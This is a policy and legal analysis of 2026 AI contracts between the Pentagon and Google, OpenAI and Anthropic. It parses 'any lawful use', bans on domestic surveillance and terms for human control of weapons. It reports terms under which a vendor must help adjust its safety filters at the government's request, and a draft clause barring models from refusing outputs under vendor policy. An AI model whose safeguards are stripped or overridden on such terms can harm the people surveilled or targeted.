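Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said Google signed its agreement for classified work at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27. The agreement amended an existing contract and permits use for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The other known terms come from a report in The Information,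 which relied on an anonymous source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified, and in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the document. Any reading of the agreement is therefore provisional.

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reproduces the main restriction. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, which here include the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

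"Not intended for" works like a label saying that a ladder isn't intended as scaffolding. The label may help the manufacturer disclaim responsibility for an accident, but it doesn't forbid the buyer to do anything. In *Kingdomware*, a command followed the language about purpose, but in Google's clause nothing stronger than "should not" follows it.

Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who argues that these words impose "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that he thinks the wording signals that such a use would be unwelcome, without making it a breach. The public terms support this reading, though one could object that the sentence begins with "the parties agree" and that courts read contracts as a whole, so the surrounding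 terms might turn "should not" into a duty.

Under one clause, Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Unlawful surveillance by the Pentagon is already outside the permission for "any lawful government purpose", so Google doesn't need the "should not" clause to object to it. The "should not" clause could add something only for lawful surveillance, which Google can't veto. A company that can't stop a use might still terminate the contract afterward, but termination for breach requires a breach, and ignoring a "should not" clause probably isn't one.

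The reported terms also favor the Pentagon on Google's safety stack, which the company might otherwise have used to block uses it disliked. Schoon, in *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, quotes The Information as reporting that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request." Bullock infers that Google apparently must remove any safeguard that prevents a lawful use. He may be right, but "assist in adjusting" seems to be the journalists' paraphrase, so outsiders can't grade the verb in the contract itself. The actual term could have limits, and it could also serve harmless purposes, such as stopping a filter from blocking an army doctor's questions about nerve agents.

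Together, the public terms make the restriction a statement of shared expectations that Google has little power to enforce. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* points out that this is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not", even though the two companies describe similar red lines. OpenAI also says it controls its own safety stack.

The Pentagon had reasons to prefer such terms. Defense officials told Axios in February that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or swiftly deploying autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company dictating how the government uses AI for national security, and worried that a vendor might raise questions at a critical moment. "Should not" states an expectation but gives Google no way to interrupt an operation.

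### The critics and Google's reply

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he called the restriction "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His colleague Andreas Kirsch wrote of "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin". Both were reacting to the same few reported sentences as everyone else, but Bullock's legal reading supports their main complaint. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page alternative that Turner had sent to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. It used firmer verbs ("won't be used") and added a neutral auditor to verify compliance with its weapons standard.

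On the day the company signed, more than 600 Google employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." A stronger verb, such as "shall not," would give Google the right to object, but that right is of limited use if Google can't see what its customer is doing.

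Google replied that it supports government agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. It told the Washington Examiner that providing API access to its commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible approach. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Turner considers this misleading. He guesses that the models run on servers inside the military's secure network, in which case Google wouldn't see the requests. Google referred to access "including on Google infrastructure", which allows for other arrangements.

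The company's spokesperson also said:

> "We remain committed to the private and public sector consensus ..."

The consensus was that AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". "Committed" sounds like a promise, but Google is committed here to an opinion it shares with unnamed others. The statement doesn't identify anything Google will do or refuse to do, and if the consensus changes, Google can change with it and remain committed. The opinion uses "should" and the passive voice. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or to surveillance too. If it applies to both, mass surveillance with appropriate oversight would be acceptable. The reported contract clause has the same ambiguity.

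It is unclear which consensus Google meant. Transformer reports that on the day of the signing Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a newsletter that the company strongly supported the consensus "regarding lawful use of AI". A consensus that lawful use is acceptable is different from one against mass surveillance, and Anthropic had publicly rejected the lawful-use position.

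"Remain" suggests continuity with an older commitment. Google's 2018 AI principles had a section titled "Applications we will not pursue", which covered certain weapons and surveillance. That section had a clear subject and a firm verb, but Google removed the prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis has defended the update by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that the principles always depended on weighing benefits against harms. Google could make the change on its own because the 2018 text was a company policy.

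## Working out what "all lawful use" permits

Every restriction in these agreements limits a permission, which in the Pentagon's recent AI deals is some version of "all lawful use". Suppose a vendor's usage policy bars customers from tracking named individuals, and an army unit wants to track a suspected arms smuggler abroad. The unit would need an exception from the vendor under that policy, but under a contract for all lawful use it would need only its own lawyers' opinion that the tracking is legal.

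The phrase "all lawful use" limits use only by the law, as the user reads it, and removes any stricter limit the vendor has added. It doesn't by itself oblige the vendor to make the model carry out every lawful request, so the model can still refuse some unless another clause deals with refusals.

### The Hegseth memo and the spread of the phrase

The phrase became Pentagon policy on January 9, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also directs the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8.

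The memo binds officials. It places no obligation on a company until the company signs a contract containing the language, but the Pentagon can decline to buy from a company that won't sign. Defense One (2026) interprets the phrase as holding AI to the same legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

Part of the memo's reasoning is that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended. But the demand about usage policies appears in a paragraph on "responsible AI" that begins by objecting to ideological "tuning". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that responsible AI has to serve the department's job of fighting wars and not a social or political agenda. The complaints about ideological tuning and usage policies are separate,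 because a model can answer every factual question truthfully and still come with a contract that forbids mass surveillance.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February, more than four months before the memo's deadline, and Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April. The phrase also spread to xAI and to the companies the Pentagon added in May. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, but the documents the government released in September did not include xAI's agreement for classified work.

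Contracts that share the phrase "all lawful use" can differ widely. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety stack, whereas Google reportedly has to help adjust its own at the government's request. Someone comparing vendors should look at what each one kept when it agreed to the phrase.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration tried to extend the phrase to the civilian government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under another provision, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors would presumably have had to switch off filters that enforced their usage policies. But the draft did not require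 them to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it is unclear what they would have had to do about refusals trained into the model.

The draft also overrode any vendor terms that conflicted with it. When the license covers any lawful purpose, every restriction that goes beyond the law conflicts with it. But the draft let the parties revise the license for a particular order if both agreed, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have kept an exception.

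Industry objected, and GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA had dropped both the "any lawful" license and the rule against refusals. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the replacement, a license "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. If an agency orders a chatbot to answer questions about veterans' benefits, that license doesn't cover analyzing protesters' social media posts, even if the analysis would be legal. But the limit applies "unless specified otherwise", so a broadly worded order could restore much of what GSA dropped.

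GSA issued the final clause in the fall as a class deviation, which departs from its own regulations and can take effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause was due to take effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it sooner and add it to existing contracts. Will's account of the changes doesn't mention any return of the March license. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. A vendor that wants to protect a restriction should therefore check the license and the scope of each order, because those determine what its policy conflicts with.

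The final version also gives the government the right to suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. This is less striking than it sounds, because customers can usually stop using a product they have bought.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two exceptions to "all lawful use," which Amodei (2026) explained on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. One was mass domestic surveillance, which he considers incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

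The objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense, but he argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to power them. An exception based on reliability could expire as models improve, while the surveillance exception had no such end point.

His statement deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. It doesn't define "mass", and its claim that the two uses were never "included in our contracts" could mean that the contracts banned them or only that they didn't provide for them. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* supports the first reading because it reports that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove prohibitions.

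Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. According to Amodei, the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the company kept its safeguards. It also threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. Amodei refused on Thursday evening, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider. OpenAI announced its deal the next night. The dispute over the penalties later went to court.

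Amodei calls the last two threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. The threats are in tension, but a customer can depend on a product and distrust its supplier without contradiction, which was roughly the Pentagon's complaint.

The two sides disagreed over whether a contract should forbid mass surveillance that the law might allow. Neither was defending a plan for such surveillance, and defense officials had said they did not intend to conduct it.

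### Bans that stand alone and bans that follow the law

Compare two invented clauses:

> The department shall not use the system to identify protesters.

> The department shall not use the system to identify protesters in violation of applicable law.

The first ban applies whether or not identifying protesters is legal. The second forbids only what the law already forbids, so it would cover less if Congress loosened the legal limits on the government identifying protesters.

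The department will interpret either clause first, because its staff decide what to type into the system. In a later dispute under the free-standing ban, a judge or arbitrator would have to decide what "identify" and "protesters" mean in this contract, and the vendor's understanding would count as much as the department's. A dispute under the other clause would be about what surveillance law permits. The department has more experience with that law and may be relying on classified legal opinions, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess it on national security.

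A free-standing ban can still be weak. If a contract bans "mass surveillance" without defining it, the department could argue that a program covering 50,000 people isn't mass surveillance.

A ban that follows the law also changes when the law does. Some of the legal authorities that OpenAI quotes from its contract are much harder to change than others.

| Authority in the excerpts | Who can change it | Date in the excerpts |
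|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Courts, by reinterpreting it, or a constitutional amendment | None |
| National Security Act and Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Congress | Only the years in their names |
| Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in law enforcement | Congress | None |
| Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president | None |
| "Applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy" | The Pentagon | None |
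| Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | January 25, 2023 |

The Hegseth memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", which seems to include the department's own directives. The memo also calls for eliminating "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. Where a contract bans only what Pentagon policy bans, waiving the policy could loosen the contract too, though the memo isn't evidence that the board has waived any rule on weapons.

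Executive policy can also become stricter, and a ban that follows current policy would then become stricter too. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order and a national security memorandum from June 2026 as a more cautious turn by the Trump administration.

### OpenAI's general grant, phrase by phrase

The published contract language starts with a general grant of permission to the Pentagon, beginning "The Department of War may use the AI System". This covers the whole department, so an agency inside it needs no further permission unless another term excludes it.

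The capital letters in "AI System" suggest that the contract defines the term elsewhere, and the definition could strongly affect whether the Pentagon can object when a filter blocks a lawful request. If the system includes OpenAI's safety stack, the Pentagon has permission to use a model with filters attached, so it has little basis for complaint. If the system is only the model, blocking the request looks more like interference with the Pentagon's rights.

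In the next phrase, "for all lawful purposes", the word "all" means OpenAI can't object to a lawful purpose it dislikes, except under the specific limits later in the contract. But an officer could pursue a lawful purpose, such as catching a foreign spy, with an illegal wiretap. The words "consistent with applicable law" rule that out by requiring the method to be lawful too. They add little else, since the law applies to the Pentagon regardless of its contracts.

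The Pentagon's use also has to be consistent with "operational requirements", which is worded as a limit. But the Pentagon decides what its operations require, so OpenAI could hardly invoke this limit to stop anything. The Pentagon might invoke it against OpenAI, for example by arguing that a safety procedure was too slow for a mission.

The sentence ends with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but doesn't specify whose. If they are OpenAI's, the company has a say in how the Pentagon uses the system. If they are the Pentagon's, the department is agreeing to follow rules that it wrote and can rewrite. Most safety procedures for language models are only a few years old, so someone could also argue that a new one isn't "well-established".

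### Does the contract fix the law "as it exists today"?

OpenAI responds to worries about changes in the law by saying that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Tillipman found limited support for this, since the contract excerpt gives a full date for only one directive. The date's position weakens that support further, because it is in the sentence requiring tests of AI in autonomous systems. The sentence before it bans directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and gives no date.

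If the Pentagon replaced the directive next year and dropped whatever it requires on human control, the dated reference would preserve at most the testing requirement. OpenAI could argue that "Department policy" means the edition named in the next sentence, which is reasonable but is not stated in the text.

The general grant is also a problem for OpenAI. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) emphasize its words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". "Applicable law" most naturally means the law that applies when the Pentagon uses the system. The surveillance language added on March 2 has the same problem, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws".

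OpenAI has some decent arguments that the contract preserves the law as it stood at signing. Courts often presume that the parties to a contract had the law of the day in mind. Listing particular statutes would also be somewhat pointless if "applicable law" already covered them, so a judge might look for another reason the parties listed them, such as preserving the current rules. A sentence in the unpublished part of the contract could settle the matter by fixing all the authorities as of the signing date. If that sentence exists, OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about military operations.

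OpenAI claims that its contract holds the Pentagon to the law as it stood in February 2026. The published text leaves that claim unproven for surveillance and doubtful for weapons. Even if the claim is right, the contract would protect only against later loosening of the law, since the Pentagon would have to obey a tighter surveillance law anyway. The gaps in the February 2026 law would remain. Amodei objected to what the law already allows, so OpenAI's claim doesn't answer his objection.

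### The case for leaving it to the law

Supporters of the phrase argue that elected officials should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the vendor is unelected. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A vendor's exceptions also depend on who runs the company. People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might object if another supplier refused to let its model help defend an ally.

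Another argument is that commanders need to know a tool will work when they need it, and a unit under missile attack can't wait for a company to interpret its usage policy. The Hegseth memo calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of public release, so vendors would constantly supply new versions, and any of them might refuse a task that the previous one performed. If every vendor had its own list of forbidden uses, soldiers would also have to remember which rules applied to which model.

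This is a good argument against letting a vendor intervene during an operation, but a much weaker one against a limit both sides wrote into the contract beforehand. Amodei says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions haven't slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. The Pentagon might know of delays that Anthropic doesn't. It could also reply that someone has to interpret even a fixed exception, and that a vendor running the safety stack could impose its own interpretation at a critical moment.

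### The case against, and what restating the law adds

Critics reply that the law hasn't kept up with the technology. Amodei's example is that the government can buy detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals fairly little, and analysts could never have combined them by hand for millions of people, but AI could do so at low cost. Congress didn't consider and approve that use. If it just hasn't acted yet, deferring to the law isn't deferring to a decision by elected officials.

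OpenAI disputes the premise, writing that in its talks the Pentagon clearly considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use doesn't cover it. Both companies could be right if they mean different things by "mass domestic surveillance." A Pentagon lawyer might sincerely consider mass surveillance illegal but not count analyzing purchased records as surveillance.

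The executive branch also does much of the interpreting, often in secret. From 2006, the US government collected millions of Americans' phone records in bulk, under a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had accepted. The public learned of the program in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute didn't authorize it. For most of that time, a vendor with an "all lawful use" contract would have had little basis for objecting, even if it had known about the program.

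Restating the law in a contract can still be useful. When an agency breaks a surveillance statute, the vendor usually has no claim of its own, because the statute protects the people under surveillance, who may never find out. If the contract repeats the rule as a limit on use, the same act also breaches the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate. OpenAI could also argue for its own reading of the law in whatever dispute process the contract provides, without waiting for a victim to sue.

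A general permission limited to lawful uses may already offer some of this protection, since it doesn't cover illegal ones. A specific rule makes a breach easier to identify and harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. But OpenAI would still have to find out about the illegal use, and it would have no grounds to object to a harmful use that was legal.

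## Reading a ban on domestic surveillance word by word

OpenAI can object to a harmful but legal use only if its contract contains a limit stricter than the law. The surveillance clauses are the most likely to set such a limit, and OpenAI has published them in two parts.

The excerpt posted on February 28, 2026 rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The previous sentence, which covers intelligence activities, lists the authorities: the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

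The March 2 language has two sentences. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI calls this additional language, so if the parties signed it, the February sentence presumably still applies.

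### What the cited laws cover

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches. Officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. They generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime.

FISA governs much of the government's spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone in the country, an agency usually needs an order from a special court. Section 702, added later, lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. This can also pick up Americans' texts, emails and calls with a target, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026).

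Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Istanbul, and her cousin in Ohio emails her. The agency gets his message without a warrant. Lawyers call this incidental collection because the agency wasn't targeting him, even though it knew that some targets would have American correspondents. Analysts may later be able to search the database for his name.

Congress has been fighting over whether such a search should require a warrant. Section 702 lapsed on June 12 during that fight, but collection continues because the special court approved a year of it in March. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by November 18 whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill.

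Executive Order 12333 contains the president's general rules for intelligence agencies and covers much of the collection that FISA doesn't, especially abroad. Laperruque notes that agencies have used it to justify programs that gathered data on millions of people and now use it to buy large commercial datasets. The March text omits the order, which the February text lists. The March list begins with "including", so it isn't complete, though OpenAI could argue that an executive order isn't one of the "applicable laws".

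### Terms that differ from ordinary speech

Most people would say the government is surveilling them if an official searches a database for their movements. Laperruque reports that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean only acquiring data. By that definition, an analyst who deliberately looks up an American in data the government already holds isn't conducting surveillance.

"Collection" can also be defined narrowly. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, describes officials using the word for the later search of data and calling the original acquisition "gathering". Its example is James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who was asked under oath in 2013 whether the NSA collects any type of data on millions of Americans. He answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Clapper later called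 the answer erroneous, so it may have been a mistake rather than a use of the narrow definition. But an official who defined both words narrowly could acquire everyone's data, deny that this was "collection", and then search the data while denying that this was "surveillance".

A "U.S. person" under FISA is a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association. A student on a visa isn't one, even though the Fourth Amendment protects many foreigners inside the country. The March text adds "nationals", which makes little difference, since it mainly adds people from American Samoa who aren't citizens.

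### Buying what the government would need a warrant to demand

The law on location data changed four months after OpenAI signed its deal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case in which police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones near the scene. Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 meters. The government argued that this was not a search, because the police obtained only two hours of data on Chatrie and he had voluntarily shared it with Google. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private, and that they don't give up that expectation by using ordinary phone services. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

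In *Chatrie*, police compelled a company to hand over data. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, who get it from weather apps, games and online advertising auctions. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports that no court appears to have squarely decided whether such a purchase is a search. Agencies have relied on the difference between buying and compelling since at least *Carpenter*, the Court's 2018 ruling on phone records. The law review article *End-Running Warrants* quotes the government's view that *Carpenter* doesn't require a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence.

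That argument is now harder to make. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that it makes little sense for constitutional protection to depend on whether the government paid. But they doubt that courts will resolve the matter soon, because agencies keep their purchases secret and litigation takes years. They also expect the government to turn to other arguments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for instance, has claimed that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern if tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number.

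Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) in March that the government could lawfully buy such data, which was the accepted position at the time. Since *Chatrie*, it is more accurate to call the purchases legally contested. Bills to require a warrant for them have not become law.

### The qualifiers and their possible readings

For each qualifier, the table gives a reading that would suit an agency wanting to use the model and a stricter reading that a court could reasonably adopt.

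| Words | Text | What an agency could say they let through | What a court could say they forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unconstrained" | February | Monitoring with any limit, such as an end date | Monitoring without limits that protect privacy |
| "Private information" | February | Data that anyone can buy, or data without names | Anything people reasonably expect to keep private |
| "As consistent with these authorities" | February | Whatever the listed authorities allow | All unconstrained monitoring |
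| "Consistent with applicable laws" | March | Any surveillance that is legal | All intentional domestic surveillance |
| "Intentionally" | March | Surveillance that is a by-product of another task | Surveillance that the user knew would result |
| "Deliberate" | March | Searches with some other stated target | Any search designed to find out about Americans |
| "U.S. persons" (March adds "and nationals") | Both | Surveillance of foreign visitors | Searches of phones in America whose owners are unknown |

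The two "consistent with" phrases are the most important because, as the agency reads them, they reduce the bans to a promise to obey the law. Tillipman says the March phrase could either limit the ban or merely reinforce it. She thinks it more likely refers to authorities the Pentagon interprets, since the rest of the published language works that way. The EFF, a digital rights group, adds that the government has often interpreted those authorities loosely enough to permit mass surveillance.

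The Pentagon could also argue that the literal ban goes too far. Suppose a judge has approved a wiretap on an American suspected of spying for Russia. Read literally, the March text would forbid the Pentagon from using the model to analyze the calls. A court might doubt that the Pentagon agreed to this, and conclude that "consistent with applicable laws" permits legal surveillance. OpenAI could reply that the ban would then add almost nothing, because the contract's general permission already excludes illegal uses. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless, but neither argument is clearly stronger.

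### A million phones and three rallies

Suppose a military command buys a year of location records on a million phones in an American city. The records include advertising IDs but no names. An analyst asks the model which phones were at three antiwar rallies, and where each of those phones is at night. For most of those phones, the nighttime location will be a home address.

The example is plausible. A report on intelligence agencies' data purchases, quoted in The Western Journal, warned that bought data could be used "to identify every person who attended a protest or rally". The Supreme Court also gave a political rally as an example of an event that officers could target with two hours of Google's records.

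The command could defend the search in several ways under the February text. It could call the search constrained, because the search covers three dates and a supervisor approved it. A single search may not be "monitoring", which suggests watching someone over time. The command could also deny that data on sale to advertisers is "private", and argue that the listed authorities permit the purchase.

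The requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose is a more serious obstacle, since wanting to know who opposes a war doesn't meet it. But the command might claim to be looking for foreign agents in the crowd. The requirement also applies only to intelligence activities, so the command might say that it was protecting a nearby base, which it doesn't consider an intelligence activity.

The March text removes most of these defenses. It doesn't contain "unconstrained", so a supervisor's approval is no excuse. It covers both the purchase and the "use" of commercially acquired data, which makes it much harder to argue that surveillance ends once the government has the records. "Identifiable" plausibly includes an advertising ID that leads to somebody's home. On any natural reading, an analyst who asks for the home addresses of people at an American rally is deliberately tracking them. Laperruque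 still sees some uncertainty about how far these words reach, and asks whether using the data to give people a social score would count.

The word "intentionally" may reopen the gap if the analyst changes the request. Suppose the analyst now asks for phones that were at the rallies and had also been near a particular foreign consulate, with the stated aim of finding foreign agents. The model searches the same million phones and returns 300, most of which belong to Americans who were applying for visas or visiting relatives who work there. The command can say it was looking for foreigners and found the Americans incidentally, as the NSA did with the cousin in Ohio.

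Tillipman warns that an intent qualifier can make compliance depend on how the government describes a task rather than on what the task does. Unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or has procedures for handling them, she writes, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

Laperruque notes that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were American, the command obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

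The argument that the tracking was incidental wouldn't always work. Lawyers often treat a result as intentional if the person knew it was practically certain to follow, and the analyst had every reason to expect Americans at an American rally. If the command then looked up the 300 phones one by one, it would be even harder to call the tracking incidental. The word "intentionally" also has an innocent purpose. Without it, the Pentagon might breach the contract whenever a model summarizing a foreign phone call mentioned an American.

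### OpenAI's case and its critics'

OpenAI said that its agreement barred bulk analysis even before the March additions. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, as saying that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to support collecting or analyzing bulk data on Americans, such as location data bought from brokers, and that "our agreement does not permit it". Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, went further, saying the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this".

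Barak's claim was doubtful as a reading of the February text, which doesn't mention purchased data. The March text supports it much better, because it names the practice that worried people and records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers it. "This limitation prohibits" would have been more direct than "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", but the Pentagon would have trouble arguing in court that it had understood something else.

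Mulligan's claim is harder to defend. The Brennan Center (2026) lists the Pentagon among the agencies that have reportedly bought location data. It also cites reports that the department was demanding to use AI on Americans' browsing and location records. Barak could still be right that the Pentagon never asked OpenAI for this, since the Pentagon may have demanded it from another company.

Some of the best-known criticism applies only to the February text. Mike Masnick, the founder of the news site Techdirt, wrote that the deal "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". As quoted by techyes, he argued that the NSA uses Executive Order 12333 to tap lines outside the United States that carry Americans' communications. The March text partly addresses this, because it bans intentional domestic surveillance without mentioning the order. The EFF's criticism applies to both texts. It objects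 that "intentionally" and "deliberate" match the government's usual defense that it collects Americans' data only incidentally.

The critics are right that the March text has a gap for searches with a plausible foreign purpose. But it does prohibit more than the February text did, as OpenAI says, and the plain request about the rallies would probably breach it. The wording doesn't determine whether OpenAI's classifiers would detect either request.

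### Whether the contract excludes the NSA

Banning the NSA from using the system would avoid many of these arguments, since the agency holds much of the incidentally collected data. But the only public evidence of such a ban is the Pentagon's affirmation, which OpenAI reported outside the contract language it quoted. The Intercept describes the affirmation as part of the additions to the contract, while Axios, which saw the new language, lists it separately and attributes it to Altman's post on X.

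Many contracts include a clause making the written text the whole agreement, which leaves assurances given during negotiations with little force. The exclusion may still be in an unpublished part of the contract, such as a list of the offices allowed to use the system. A reporter for The Atlantic, whose article appears in the AI Incident Database, asked both sides about the contract. The Pentagon declined to answer. OpenAI's spokesperson repeated that the Pentagon had agreed not to use the system for domestic surveillance, but did not answer specific questions.

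The scope of "intelligence agencies" is also unclear. Astral Codex Ten counts nine of them in the Pentagon, including the NSA. Five are the intelligence branches of the armed services, and a lawyer could argue that these are parts of those services rather than agencies. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, isn't an intelligence agency under any usual definition. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's record and powers, but asks how it would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff.

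### Anthropic's "mass domestic surveillance"

Anthropic's exception for mass domestic surveillance has none of OpenAI's qualifiers about intent or consistency with the law. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly sought an explicit prohibition that it could enforce itself. The EFF cites reports that the Pentagon agreed to follow Anthropic's red lines only "as appropriate", which would have let it decide when they applied.

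But Anthropic has not published a definition of the phrase either, and "mass", like "unconstrained", narrows the ban by an unspecified amount. In the rally example, the analyst searches a million phones and gets back perhaps a few thousand. The search is mass surveillance if "mass" refers to the people whose data the model examines, but the Pentagon could say that it refers to the people the model identifies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases en masse, which it says it doesn't do. If a contract used the phrase in that sense, the government would be allowed to build the databases.

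Amodei's objection to combining purchased records suggests he means something much broader, and a court might consider his public explanation if the contract didn't define the term. OpenAI's March text is stricter on its face about surveillance of a single American, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be "mass". Anthropic's phrase would be stricter about a legal search that has a foreign target but exposes thousands of Americans, if "mass" refers to everyone whose data the model examines.

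## Testing "human responsibility" and "human oversight" for weapons

The weapons limits in these agreements depend on another set of loose terms, which describe what people do when software helps choose targets. The terms require very different amounts of human involvement, though companies and officials often use them interchangeably. A weapon can meet some of them without anyone approving its targets.

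### Seven terms for human involvement

Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that there is no consensus on what terms such as "human in the loop" mean in practice. The table gives the usual meaning of each term, though a contract could define any of them differently.

| Term | What a person has to do | When | Power to stop the weapon |
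|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Bear the duty or blame for the outcome | Before or after the attack | Not required |
| Human accountability | Answer to someone for the outcome | After | Not required |
| Human judgment | Make an informed decision to use force | Before, perhaps hours before | Not required after launch |
| Human oversight | Supervise the system or review its performance | During or after | Sometimes |
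| Human on the loop | Watch the weapon and intervene if it goes wrong | During | Yes, if they notice in time |
| Human in the loop | Approve the attack | Just before | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Meaningful human control | Understand the attack and have a real chance to prevent it | Before, and often during | Yes |

Oversight is especially elastic, since reading a monthly report could count. Google's reported clause pairs it with "control" but qualifies both with "appropriate".

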